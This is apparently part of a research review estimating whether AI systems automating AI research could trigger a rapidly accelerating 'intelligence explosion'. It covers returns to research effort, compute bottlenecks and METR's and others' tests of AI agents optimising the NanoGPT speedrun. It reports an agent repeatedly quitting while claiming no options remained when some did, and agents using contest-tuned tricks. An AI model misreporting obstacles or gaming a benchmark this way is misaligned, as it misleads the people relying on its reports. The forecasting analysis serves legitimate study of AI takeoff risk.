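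The separate exponents, λ and β, are even less certain than r. For computer vision, the 90% interval is 0.29 to 6.0 for λ and 0.22 to 4.1 for β. An error that makes λ too high tends to make β too high as well, so their ratio is easier to estimate than either exponent. But the difference between λ and β determines how quickly the pace of progress changes. The data are therefore an even weaker guide to how sharp an acceleration would be than to whether one would occur.

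### From other software to language models

Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, start from the same estimates but argue that they are too low for modern AI because they count only gains in training efficiency. Developers also improve models after the main training run, by fine-tuning them or connecting them to tools, and make them produce text faster. These gains multiply one another. Eth and Davidson think that counting them could raise r by up to a factor of two, and that counting new capabilities as well might raise it by another factor of two.

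Eth and Davidson also give a rough estimate for algorithms of all kinds. The median family of algorithms improved by 28% a year on large problems. Between 1970 and 2014, the number of American programming jobs rose about 12-fold and the number of computer-science degrees 20- to 25-fold, or very roughly 7% a year. Dividing 28 by 7 gives an r of 4. They advise treating this estimate with particular caution, and they are right to, since most programmers don't do research on algorithms.

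Their best guess for r is between 1 and 4. They lower it to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed number of chips, because past researchers had more computing power every year. These adjustments are judgements, and together they are larger than the difference between most of the estimates and 1. Under the final range, a slowdown and an acceleration are both quite possible.

In *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025), Anson Ho and Whitfill applied the same statistical method to language models. They measured effort by the number of papers on both natural language processing and deep learning. Their central estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models range from about 1.2 to 1.9, with language models the highest. Of the three 90% intervals, only the one for language models does not extend below 1.

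That would be good evidence for an acceleration if papers measured effort well. Ho and Whitfill doubt that they do, and made a second estimate from one company's resources. Between 2022 and 2025, OpenAI's staff grew about 2.3-fold a year and its spending on computing power about 3.7-fold. To combine the two, they gave computing power a weight of 0.67, which is their estimate of its share of research spending, and staff a weight of 0.33. In natural logarithms, total effort then grew by

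0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85 = 1.15 a year,

or about 3.2-fold. They took software to be improving about threefold a year, which is 1.1 in logarithms. So r is 1.1 ÷ 1.15, or about 0.96.

The weights make little difference to r. Ho and Whitfill think the share of computing power could be anywhere from 0.59 to 0.75, and r falls only from 0.99 to 0.93 across that range. Leaving out computing power and counting only staff makes a much bigger difference, raising r to 1.1 ÷ 0.85, or 1.3.

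The two estimates that count the resources used for experiments, OpenAI's computing power and Stockfish's tests, are both slightly below 1, while the estimates that count authors or papers are all above 1. Two cases are too few to prove anything, and chess programming differs from AI research in many ways. But we would expect this pattern if some of the progress attributed to people in the author counts actually came from more experiments.

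The r of 0.96 also applies to a company whose computing power keeps growing. With fixed chips, Ho and Whitfill's simplest assumption about how well extra researchers can substitute for computing power cuts all their estimates to a third of their value, which puts even the highest below 1. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) try to estimate how good a substitute researchers are, using data from four AI companies.

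### Three, six or ten times a year

Ho and Whitfill's calculation depends heavily on how fast AI software improves, and published estimates of that rate differ by a factor of three or more.

The lowest of the common figures is a gain of about threefold a year. Eth and Davidson cite an Epoch AI analysis which found that the computing power needed to train a language model to a given standard halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023, a 2.8-fold gain each year. The time needed to match GPT-2 fell 700-fold in seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year.

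Chan and colleagues use a doubling time of 4.5 months for recent training efficiency, or a gain of about sixfold a year. This is faster than Epoch AI's rate, which would make sense if progress has sped up. Ho and Whitfill suggest that progress may have sped up with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

The figure of about tenfold a year comes from prices. According to an informal analysis that Eth and Davidson cite, the cost of running a model of a given quality has halved about every 3.6 months since late 2021. Some of that fall reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, but they think software explains most of it. They settle on a doubling time of six months, or fourfold a year, for both training and running models.

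We calculate r by dividing the logarithm of the yearly gain in software by the logarithm of the yearly growth in effort. If software improved threefold while effort tripled, r is 1. If effort grew fivefold instead, r is ln 3 ÷ ln 5, or about 0.68.

| Yearly gain in software | r if effort doubled | r if effort tripled | r if effort grew fivefold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 1.6 | 1.0 | 0.68 |
| 6-fold | 2.6 | 1.6 | 1.1 |
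| 10-fold | 3.3 | 2.1 | 1.4 |

With OpenAI's growth in staff and computing power, which is close to the middle column, r is 0.96 for a threefold gain a year, 1.6 for sixfold and 2.0 for tenfold. The choice of rate matters more than all the statistical refinements. Even the lowest rate is uncertain. Epoch AI's 95% interval for the doubling time runs from 5 months, which gives an r of 1.4, to 14 months, which gives 0.5.

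The highest values in the table are probably misleading. A tenfold fall in price comes partly from chip designers and from engineers who make models cheaper to run. An estimate that includes their results should also include their effort, which would lower r. A recent burst of progress also breaks the assumption of a steady path, as it did with Stockfish. If software gains have risen from threefold to sixfold within a few years, we can't divide the new rate by the growth in effort and assume that the answer will hold.

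But the lowest value, Ho and Whitfill's 0.96, has a similar problem. They compare the growth of OpenAI's resources since 2022 with a rate of software progress that comes largely from earlier years, so their value is too low if software has improved faster since then. AI companies could settle much of this by publishing how fast their algorithmic efficiency has grown. Cunningham and colleagues list that growth among the biggest unknowns, and they think companies could publish such figures without giving away secrets.

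### Who counts as a researcher

Erdil and colleagues point out that a narrow count of researchers tends to grow faster than a broad one, because a new field starts with very few people. Their figures for computer vision imply that the number of authors in their sample nearly doubled every year. They counted only authors whose papers also concerned deep learning, and many of these people had presumably worked on vision before adopting it. If so, total effort grew more slowly than the count, and r is higher than the estimate.

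Counting papers may also understate how fast research has grown, because leading AI companies keep much of their work secret. If the research behind the best language models grew faster than the number of papers, Ho and Whitfill's highest estimate, the one for language models, is too high. Their figures for OpenAI avoid this problem but leave out everyone who works elsewhere.

That omission matters because ideas move between fields. Transformers, for example, use residual connections, shortcuts that carry information past some of a network's layers. This technique draws heavily on computer vision research, but a count of papers on language leaves out the people who developed it. OpenAI has also built on work by university researchers it never employed.

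Ho and Whitfill think these spillovers probably make r look too low, because staff and computing power have grown more slowly at universities than at AI companies. If half of the effort behind OpenAI's progress came from universities, where total effort grew by 50% a year, combined effort would have grown about 2.2-fold a year instead of 3.2-fold, and r would be 1.4 instead of 0.96. The size of the correction is uncertain, since many academic ideas may not work in the largest models.

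Another difficulty is that effort responds to progress as well as causing it, because people choose what to work on. Chess programmers may run more tests when they have a promising idea, and AI companies hire more staff when progress is fast. Erdil and colleagues say that these choices could bias their chess estimate in either direction, and they found no good way to correct for it.

### Progress that depended on more chips

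Chips and software have improved together for as long as anyone has measured either. Epoch AI's companion article suggests that the two are linked, because better hardware lets researchers try more complex ideas. Studies that measure research effort only by counting authors attribute to people discoveries that also required a growing supply of computing power. The same people would have made fewer discoveries with a fixed number of chips, so these studies' estimates are too high for the thought experiment.

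Larger models may also open up new improvements. Eth and Davidson suggest that each increase in scale gave researchers new, easily discovered methods that help only in models of that size. If the number of chips stops growing, researchers have to keep working at the same scale, and the remaining improvements get harder to find sooner than we would predict from past data.

Some methods save a larger share of computing power the more of it a company uses. Gundlach and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tested the main innovations of 2012 to 2023 on small models. Using these tests and other published results, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain in training efficiency at small scale, whereas an earlier estimate had put the total gain over that period at about 22,000-fold. Most of the difference came from the switch from LSTMs, an older type of network,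 to transformers, whose advantage grows with the size of the training run.

A 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is about 2.5-fold a year, while a 100-fold gain is only 1.5-fold a year. With the same growth in effort, the lower rate would cut r by more than half. The larger figure may still be right for a company that trains very large models. With a fixed number of chips, that company would keep the advantage transformers already give it, but it couldn't gain more by scaling them up. Its AI researchers would need to find new methods that work better at its existing scale.

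But better software lets the same chips run more experiments. If a company can train a given model with a tenth of the computing power, it can run ten times as many experiments of that kind. Eth and Davidson also point out that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models that used less than a thousandth as much computing power. These arguments make it less likely that progress will stop completely. They don't remove the bias in the historical figures, which come entirely from a period when companies could have both more efficient experiments and more chips.

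### Better data

The AI researcher Beren Millidge argued in 2025 that much of what looks like progress in algorithms is progress in data. When a new model matches an older one using a third of the computing power, its developers may have found a better training method, or they may have trained it on clearer text and better exercises. Studies that compare models from different years usually can't separate these two causes.

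The measured gain is still real, since A includes both, but effort is easy to undercount. Companies pay people outside their research teams to write examples and check answers, and they collect data from millions of users. A study that leaves out this work overstates how productive the researchers were, so its estimate of r is too high. Some of the missing work may also be hard to automate.

AI systems may be able to do much of the work of improving training data themselves. Ho and Whitfill mention that AI systems could filter text, check solutions and generate more varied problems. In that case, better data would be part of the feedback loop, and data-driven gains could continue after full automation. This seems most likely in mathematics and programming, where a computer can often check the answer. It is much less clear in fields where checking an answer requires an expert or a slow experiment.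 Cunningham and colleagues cite research suggesting that most progress in algorithms lets models learn more from the data they have, which would make a shortage of data less serious.

### What experiments could add

Several of these errors, especially the unmeasured contribution of growing computing power, make r look too high for a company with a fixed supply of chips. Spillovers and overlooked capabilities make it look too low. Nobody knows the sizes of these errors well enough to add them up. I put more weight on the errors from computing power, because computing power is what changes in the thought experiment, but they don't justify a confident claim that r is below 1.

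More statistics of the same kind are unlikely to resolve this, since staff, computing power and software all grew together. Ho and Whitfill therefore propose experiments. A company could give randomly chosen researchers different amounts of computing power and compare what they discover. It could also train models with old and new algorithms on the same data, to separate the two kinds of progress, or check whether methods found in small training runs still help in larger ones. The last experiment is hard for outsiders, because testing a method at the largest scale means paying for one of the largest training runs.

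## What repeated search on one task shows

A few searches have a fixed goal and a log of the size and date of every improvement, which field-wide estimates of r lack. The best known is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Under the rules in *Modded-NanoGPT* (Jordan, 2024), contestants get eight Nvidia H100 chips and a fixed body of training text. They can change almost anything else, as long as the model reaches a loss of 3.28 (loss measures how badly a model predicts text it hasn't seen). They must also submit enough repeated runs to show that the model reaches the target reliably.

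Since the chips stay the same, a faster time means higher software quality, A. By early 2025 the time had fallen from 45 minutes to 3, and the text the model had to read had fallen from 10 billion tokens to 0.73 billion. *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* finds that savings in computation closely track savings in time across the records, so most of the gain comes from doing less arithmetic rather than doing the same arithmetic faster.

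### Smaller gains at a steady price

In *Expenditure Horizon*, METR (2026), a research organisation that tests what AI systems can do, analysed the 82 records set between May 2024 and April 2026. Together, these records made training 33 times faster. The series bends sharply at record 19, in January 2025.

| | Records 1 to 19 | Records 19 to 82 |
|---|---|---|
| Training time | 45 to 3.1 minutes | 3.1 to 1.4 minutes |
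| New records per month | 2.4 | about 4 |
| Average cut in time per record | 14% | 1.3% |
| Human work per 1% gain | just over 1 hour | about 16 hours |

The average gain therefore shrank about tenfold. But METR finds that the average gain has held steady since the bend, and records have come more often than before. The contest also attracted more people, so we can't judge how hard each record was to find from the number of records per month. We need to know how many hours of work went into them.

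Nobody logged those hours, so METR estimated them. Two prolific contributors estimated that six of their records took 142 hours in total, for a combined gain of 9.8%, or about 14 hours per 1%. METR also had an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, estimate the work behind each record from the code changes and discussion. Its estimates averaged 10 hours per 1%. On the same six records, the model's total was 37% below the contributors' total, so METR multiplied all the model's estimates by 1.58, which gives about 16 hours per 1%. At $150 an hour, a 1% gain costs roughly $2,500.

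These figures are shaky. For one record, the contributor remembered 40 hours of work, while the AI model's estimate was about seven. METR's estimate of 1,650 hours for all 82 records leaves out about 500 hours that one contributor spent over the year thinking and talking about ideas in general. It also leaves out people who tried but never set a record.

Such omissions make the estimates of work per improvement too low, but they hide an upward trend only if the missing work grew over time. METR's instructions told the AI model that later records involve more complicated code, and its estimates still showed no upward trend. The contributors also said that finding an improvement took about as long as it used to, because their tools and intuition had improved while the remaining ideas had become harder to find. If they are right, the work per improvement has stayed steady because the searchers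 have improved fast enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding ideas.

The growth equation gives very different values of β and r for different parts of this series. If λ is 1, the effort needed for a 1% gain rises in proportion to A^β. Comparing that effort before and after record 19 gives a β of about 1.4 and an r of about 0.7, below the threshold for acceleration. The later records alone cover a doubling of A with no clear rise in effort, so β is close to zero and r is far above 1. I wouldn't base a forecast on either estimate. The first depends on how to explain the bend in the series. The second relies on a single doubling and on guesses about effort, and METR doubts that the effort needed would stay flat over a wider range.

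### Borrowed ideas and the Muon optimizer

The most likely explanation is that contestants ran out of ideas that other people had already worked out. In an earlier note, METR (2026) classified the first 77 records by where their main idea came from. The first 20 mostly brought the code up to date with published research. Ideas imported with little change made training 6.7 times faster, adaptations of existing work sped it up by a further factor of 3, and ideas that originated in the contest by a further factor of 1.6. An original idea took about eight times as much work per 1% gain as an imported one.

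So the early gains took fewer hours partly because other people had already done some of the work. Record 12, for example, cut the time by 30%, from 7.2 minutes to 5, mainly by switching to a newly released software library called FlexAttention. METR's total doesn't include the hours the library's developers spent on it. If it did, the hours needed for a given gain before the bend would be higher, and β would be lower than 1.4.

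The contest's most famous original idea is the Muon optimizer, a rule for adjusting a model's internal numbers as it learns. It first appeared in record 3, in October 2024, after four months without a new record, and cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. Within seven weeks the record was down to 5 minutes.

Muon can account for only part of that fall, though it looks like a breakthrough restarting progress. Muon contributed to record 3, and two later records improved it or spread its work across the chips. Multiplying the three gains gives a factor of about 1.6. The rest of the fall came from changes such as updating the model's design and adding FlexAttention. Muon may have had a larger effect outside the contest, since the developers of two much bigger models, Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5, adopted it.

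The record then stalled near 3 minutes from January to July 2025, before falling by another 20% in three months. The recovery came from many small changes rather than another advance as large as Muon. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* lists 16 changes, none of which saved more than about 4 seconds. Contestants also still produced original ideas, such as Record 58's new way for the model to relate words to one another, which its inventor chose after trying about 30 ideas over a Christmas break. It made training 3.1% faster. Since progress slowed, no new record has beaten the previous one by more than 8%, and new ideas have not restored the late-2024 rate of improvement.

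### Six AI models start from record 78

METR then had six AI models, including GPT-5, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.8, work on the contest as autonomous agents. They started from record 78, a time of 85.56 seconds set in March 2026. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days on running the model and its experiments.

An agent that times hundreds of programs and keeps the fastest will seem to make progress even if all the programs are equally fast, because some runs are faster by luck. METR therefore retimed every claimed improvement at least 40 times. The gains of GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared, while the retiming showed that GPT-5.5 had made training about 1% faster and Opus 4.8 about 1.5%.

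METR compares agents with people by finding the budget at which both would achieve the same gain, which it calls the expenditure horizon. Above that budget, people would achieve more for the same money. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5.

The returns also faded quickly. At $2,500 per 1%, a horizon of $3,300 means Opus 4.8 had gained about 1.3% after spending that much. The rest of its budget added only 0.1 or 0.2 percentage points. GPT-5.5 had made almost all its progress by $2,300. People would have gained about 4% for $10,000.

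The horizons depend heavily on the price of human work. If a 1% gain costs people $1,000, the horizon for Opus 4.8 falls to $120, and if it costs $10,000, the horizon rises to $14,400. METR also thinks its agents ran experiments wastefully, since experiments made up 70 to 90% of most budgets. But where a curve has gone flat, cheaper experiments would only have let the agents reach the same plateau for less money.

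GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the program, but most were different combinations of the same few settings, which helps explain the plateau. The contest's maintainer judged about 70% of the two best models' ideas good enough to accept, but these accounted for only 50–60% of the speed-up. His favourite idea, which GPT-5.5 found by timing each training step, reorganised the code that feeds text to the chips. He would have rejected tricks such as freezing part of the model just before it reached the target, because they are tuned too closely to this one contest.

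Record 78 was a hard starting point because it already included improvements from other AI agents. On the apple-picking model, some of the easiest improvements had therefore already been found. METR had first tried starting from record 12, where far more improvements remained, but the AI models had learned about later records in training, and Opus 4.7 proposed to apply "known speedrun improvements".

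### What other agents gained per attempt

Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes a much larger search. The AI company let two coding agents, running on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, work for two weeks on a version of the contest in which contestants can change little besides the optimizer. The goal is to reach the target loss in as few training steps as possible. The agents made about 10,000 runs, and the better agent reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with the human record of 2,990.

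Prime Intellect concludes that the agents are very good at tuning and combining methods but need new human records to keep improving. In the first session, the Claude agent cut the number of steps from an initial 3,500 to 3,100. The second session started with everything both agents had learned but lowered the best result only to 3,037. Human contestants meanwhile moved ahead with new methods. In the third session, the agents combined those methods with their own and took the record back. In a separate session where every idea had to be new, the agents failed to improve on the baseline.

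An agent could also wrongly conclude that it had run out of options. The Claude agent repeatedly ended its work, saying it had no promising options left, when it had stopped looking outside its own notes. After one restart, it checked the contest's public submissions again and found Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that became part of its best program.

Smaller searches show that we can learn little from the number of attempts alone. *Aster (2026)* reports that an AI agent, also called Aster, cut the main speedrun record from 96.8 to 95.2 seconds in eight iterations by improving how the program moves data in and out of memory.

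| Search | Attempts | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Karpathy's agent, on his own training code | about 700 changes | 11% |
| Aster, on the main speedrun | 8 iterations | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.5 in METR's test, from record 78 | about 650 versions | 1% |
| Prime Intellect's agents, on the optimizer contest | about 10,000 runs | 2% beyond the human record |

Karpathy's agent made about as many attempts as GPT-5.5 but gained about eleven times as much, probably in part because Karpathy had tuned his code largely by himself, whereas dozens of people had competed to improve the speedrun. Aster's eight iterations may look efficient only because failed searches go unpublished. METR says reports of successes such as AlphaEvolve's are hard to generalise from for the same reason.

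### Whether a better model would stop at the same point

The diminishing returns of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 are good evidence that those models, with METR's tools, could find little more to improve at record 78. But further improvements were possible, and human contestants later cut the time to 79.7 seconds, 7% faster than the agents' starting point. According to BestHub's *Recursive AI’s First Results*, an automated research system built by the company Recursive then reached 77.5 seconds. Its budget may have been very different from METR's, but it started from a better program and still found a larger gain than either of METR's best agents.

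Earlier models had stopped improving even sooner. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark (2025)* gave AI agents one speedrun record and asked them to reproduce the next. Leading models of the time, such as R1 and o3-mini, struggled to match the human speed-ups even with a detailed description of the changes. Later agents passed that plateau within a year, so it was not the limit of machine search.

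Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* compares generations of its models on the same task. Anthropic gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI system and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing a set of correctness checks. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

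The speed-up rose from about 3 times to 52 times in eleven months, or from about 1.6 doublings to 5.7. If Opus 4 ran out of easy improvements at around 3 times, its successors clearly had not. But Anthropic gives only an average for each model and doesn't show how the gain changed with more attempts, so Opus 4 may not have reached a plateau. Anthropic also warns that the size of the speed-up depends on how much room for improvement the starting code leaves, and that it doesn't measure real-world training speed. The starting code was far from optimal, since it could be made to run 52 times faster. Record 78 was already fairly close to optimal, so a 1.5% gain there could be harder to achieve than a large multiple on Anthropic's task.

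A better model might find the same improvements as a weaker one for less money, in which case both would reach the same plateau. Or it might find improvements that the weaker model would almost never find at any price, which would raise the plateau. In a review of ways to measure AI ability, METR (2026) cites a study of several model generations in which most of the gains came from being able to do more tasks, and do them reliably, rather than from greater efficiency. This supports the second possibility, as does METR's own test, in which Opus 4.1 plateaued at zero and Opus 4.8 at about 1.5%.

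The plateau rose, but only by 1.5 percentage points. None of these searches tests whether such rises could sustain themselves, because a faster program for training a tiny model doesn't make the agent that wrote it smarter. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that METR hadn't tested the newest models, including Claude Opus 5. Repeating the test from record 78 with each new model would show whether the rises in the plateau are getting larger or smaller.

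### Why a contest may thin faster than the field

A contest needs fixed rules to be fair, but those rules exclude some improvements. In January 2025, when the official record was 2.99 minutes, one contestant reached 2.77 by changing how the program splits text into tokens. The result didn't count because contestants may not change the training text. A company training a model for its own use could have kept the 7% reduction in time and looked for more gains of the same kind.

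The speedrun's training time also has a rough lower limit. BestHub reports that Recursive's system closed 18% of the gap between the human record and the limit set by the hardware, which puts that limit at about 67 seconds. Further work on the same method could then save at most another 13% or so of the training time, and only a method that needs less arithmetic could save more. In another of Anthropic's examples, Claude agents quickly approached the top of a fixed scale. They worked on an open problem in AI safety, how a weaker model can supervise a stronger one. The score ran from the weak supervisor's own performance to that of a strong model trained on correct answers. Two researchers covered 23% of that distance in about a week. The agents covered 97% after 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, which left only three points for better agents to gain.

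Researchers outside a contest can respond to a plateau by choosing another problem, training a larger model or using a different kind of data. This is a good reason to expect returns to diminish more slowly across AI research as a whole than on any one task within it. The effort needed for a 1% gain on a task after 78 records is weak evidence of the effort needed for the first improvements to something nobody has tried to optimise.

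But these tasks make search unusually easy. A speedrun test takes less than two minutes and produces a numerical score, and most agents work best under those conditions. METR notes that much of AI research has no ready-made number to maximise. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5, a later model than Mythos Preview, describes the model as "not close to substituting" for Anthropic's research staff.

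Some of the gains also don't carry over fully to larger models. Jordan tried an October 2024 version of the speedrun program on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, twelve times the usual size. It matched an earlier program's performance at 40% of the cost, a 2.5-fold saving, whereas on the small model the same version was more than three times faster than the original. The maintainer thought that most of the agents' changes in METR's test would be less useful for other models than typical human contributions. An improvement that works only in the contest raises the contest's A but not the A that determines how many AI researchers a company can run.

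## Computing power, waiting time and work that stays with people

Most AI research is slower and more expensive than the NanoGPT speedrun. Testing a new training method for large models might take weeks on many chips, and people may have to supply the data or judge the results. If the AI workforce grows a thousandfold while these other inputs stay fixed, progress may speed up by much less than a thousandfold.

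Cunningham and colleagues list human labour, data and three uses of computing power as possible bottlenecks. Companies need computing power to train their final models, to run AI researchers and to test research ideas. Most of the dispute is about the last use, called experimental compute.

Their model also shows how a bottleneck can stop an acceleration that has already begun. Suppose a 1% rise in software quality, A, adds 0.3% to the speed of improvement, dA/dt, because researchers have more knowledge to build on. The same rise also makes AI systems 0.8% more capable, and each 1% of capability adds another 1% to that speed. The total effect is 0.3 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.1%, and progress accelerates because the total is above 1%. If experiments then run short, an extra 1% of capability might add only 0.5%. The total drops to 0.3 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.7%, and progress slows down.

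### How easily researchers can replace computing power

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers become 1% more expensive relative to computing power. σ is the percentage by which a company would then increase its computing power per researcher to get the same research done at the lowest cost. It is very high for two brands of petrol and zero for nuts and bolts, since extra nuts are useless without bolts, however cheap the nuts are.

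The important boundary is at 1. If σ is 1 or more, enough extra researchers can make up for any shortage of experimental compute. If σ is below 1, the pace of progress has a ceiling that no number of researchers can raise. Economists usually write this as

F = [γ × K^ρ + (1 − γ) × L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ,

where F is effective research effort, K is experimental compute, L is research labour and γ is the weight on compute. When σ is below 1, ρ is negative, so L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. With K fixed at 1, F approaches γ^(1/ρ). If γ is 0.5 and σ is 0.83, then ρ is −0.2 and the ceiling is 0.5^(−5), or 32 times the starting level.

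Davidson applies this formula to AI research in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). The table uses his value of 0.5 for γ and his assumption that the pace of progress rises in proportion to F.

| σ | Pace with 1,000 times the labour | Pace with 100,000 times the labour | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 0.71 | 4.9 times | 5.5 times | 6 times |
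| 0.83 | 10 times | 20 times | 32 times |
| 0.91 | 18 times | 66 times | 1,024 times |
| 1 | 32 times | 316 times | none |

Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to an estimate of about 0.7 for the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing, a measure of how easily one can replace the other. If AI research were similar, even an unlimited number of brilliant AI researchers would speed up software progress only about sixfold.

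Davidson gives several reasons to distrust that comparison. Economists typically estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital varies about twofold, whereas automation might change it by a factor of thousands. The data also cover factories adding workers, not workers becoming much cleverer or thinking faster. Estimates over longer periods tend to be closer to 1, perhaps because firms eventually reorganise production around whichever input is plentiful. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers could reorganise their work within weeks.

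He considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and thinks σ is most likely between 0.83 and 1. This range is an informed guess, based largely on what he and the AI researchers he spoke to think unlimited research labour could achieve. He also says that the exact value within the range makes little difference early on. The table only partly supports this, because with a thousandfold rise in labour the results for the two ends of the range already differ by a factor of three.

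### What AI laboratories' spending suggests

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for AI research directly. Their model replaces research effort, E, in the growth equation with the mixture F:

dA/dt = θ × A^(1−β) × F(K, L)^λ,

where θ is a constant. After full automation, L grows in proportion to A, while K stays fixed.

If σ is above 1, labour eventually dominates the mixture and progress accelerates when r is above 1, as before. If σ is exactly 1, F equals K^γ × L^(1−γ), so doubling labour less than doubles effective effort, and progress accelerates only if r is above 1/(1 − γ). With a γ of 0.67, r must exceed 3, which is why Ho and Whitfill cut their estimates to a third for a company with a fixed stock of chips.

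If σ is below 1, F is limited by its ceiling. A lasting acceleration would then require a negative β, meaning that each improvement makes the next one easier to find. Whitfill and Wu find this fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then produce an intelligence explosion. But this condition describes the long run, and a company could see a large speed-up before it neared the ceiling.

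To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period. Laboratories should respond by spending a larger share of their budgets on computing power if it substitutes well for researchers, and a larger share on people if it substitutes poorly. The share spent on computing power rose, and the estimated σ is 2.58, well above the boundary between poor and good substitutes.

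Their second version of the model counts near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing power. It divides a laboratory's experimental compute by the computing power of its frontier training runs. The computing power used in those runs grew faster than its price fell, so each near-frontier experiment became more expensive relative to wages. Laboratories were therefore spending a larger share on an input whose relative price had risen, which implies that researchers and experiments are complements rather than substitutes. This version gives a σ of −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

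Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for experimental compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They also had to use total headcounts and piece together many wages from job postings and salary websites.

The assumption about experimental compute is most damaging to the second estimate. If the ratio never changes, the number of near-frontier experiments in the data doesn't change either. Experimental compute then cancels out of the equation, and only a relationship between headcount, prices and the size of training runs remains. This makes it hard to learn how laboratories trade off researchers against experiments, and Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong. Still, accounting for the size of training runs completely changed the result, which should not have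 happened if the first version were correct.

### Whether experiments have to grow with the models

Suppose a company with a fixed number of chips doubles the quality of its software. It can now train a model of any given ability with half the computing power, so it can run twice as many experiments on models of that ability. But its largest training run still uses as many chips as before. If a useful experiment needs, say, 1% of that run's computing power, the company can run no more of these experiments than it could before the improvement.

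If experiments on models of a fixed ability are enough, doubling A doubles both inputs, the AI workforce and the number of experiments, so F doubles too. The threshold for r then returns to 1 whatever the value of σ. If useful experiments require frontier models, a σ below 1 eventually stops the acceleration.

An intermediate case is also possible, in which each doubling of A brings δ doublings in the number of useful experiments. If σ is below 1, the scarcer input eventually limits the rate of progress, and progress keeps accelerating only if r is above 1/δ. This threshold is 2 if δ is 0.5 and 1.25 if δ is 0.8.

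Small experiments are the most obvious way around the problem. A laboratory whose experimental compute is a third of its frontier run doesn't have enough to run a single full-sized test, but it can run 333 tests at a thousandth of the size. Whitfill and Wu consider this option but note that a constant gain from smaller tests doesn't change the conditions for an explosion. The effect would last only if researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, so that they could learn from tests at a thousandth of the frontier size, then a two-thousandth, and so on.

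It is unclear how much progress AI researchers could make with small tests, because these understate the benefit of methods such as transformers, whose advantage grows with scale. Researchers can train models of several small sizes to see whether a method's advantage grows, but the pattern may change at larger sizes.

Davidson also notes that over the past ten years, the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI computing power, so near-frontier experiments have become scarcer. If such experiments were essential, he argues, algorithmic progress should have slowed, and it didn't. This is good evidence that laboratories can learn a great deal from smaller tests. It is weaker evidence about a company with a fixed number of chips, because total experimental compute grew enormously over those ten years.

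Better-designed experiments would help as well. If 19 ideas in 20 fail, and a failure is obvious a tenth of the way through the test, stopping early cuts the average cost of testing an idea to

0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.145

of a full test. The same chips can then test about seven times as many ideas. AI researchers might also choose better ideas to test, or make the code for experiments run faster. Each of these gains is limited, since an experiment can't cost less than nothing and no one can stop a test before it begins. But several sevenfold gains would be enough for a very large speed-up before the limits mattered.

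Some improvements, such as better tools or better software around an existing model, need few large experiments. Davidson suggests that AI systems may need only one productive route to improvement, so a shortage of computing power would stop progress only if it blocked every route. He tentatively estimates a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute rises 100,000-fold within a year without new chips. At a sixfold gain a year, that is over six years of software progress, much more than a fast takeoff requires.

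### Waiting for results

Experiments take time as well as chips. Suppose a researcher spends a week designing and interpreting each experiment and another week waiting for it to finish. That allows 26 rounds a year. An AI system that did all the thinking instantly could complete 52, only twice as many.

The company could instead run each experiment on seven times as many chips and finish it in a day. With the same total experimental compute, it would run a seventh as many experiments at once but could complete 365 rounds a year, and each could build on the last. This works for small and medium-sized experiments, but less well for a training run that already uses most of the company's chips.

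Improvements that require a new frontier model have to wait for the next three-month training run, but a company can also give its existing model further training, better tools or faster code in days or weeks. The AI researchers running on that model benefit immediately.

The company can also train for less time. A run that lasts one month instead of three uses a third of the computing power, which is equivalent to losing about 1.6 doublings of A. If A doubles every 4.5 months, the company loses seven months of progress to save two, which isn't worthwhile. If progress is ten times faster, A doubles every two weeks, and the shorter run loses about three weeks of progress to save two months.

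The best length for a training run that must end by a certain date depends on how fast training methods improve. A run that starts T months before that date uses the methods available at its start. If the efficiency of training methods, A, grows at a rate g and the chips are fixed, the effective amount of training is proportional to T × e^(−gT), which is largest when T is 1/g. If A doubles every 4.5 months, the best length is about six and a half months. If progress is ten times faster, it is about 20 days. Training time therefore doesn't have to keep progress at its old pace, although a very short run leaves little time to notice and correct mistakes.

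*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that a fixed lag of a few years between AI research effort and technological progress in general would delay a surge in progress but not cancel it. This is right for a delay that occurs once, but Ord's generation time recurs in every round of self-improvement.

### Data from people and the physical world

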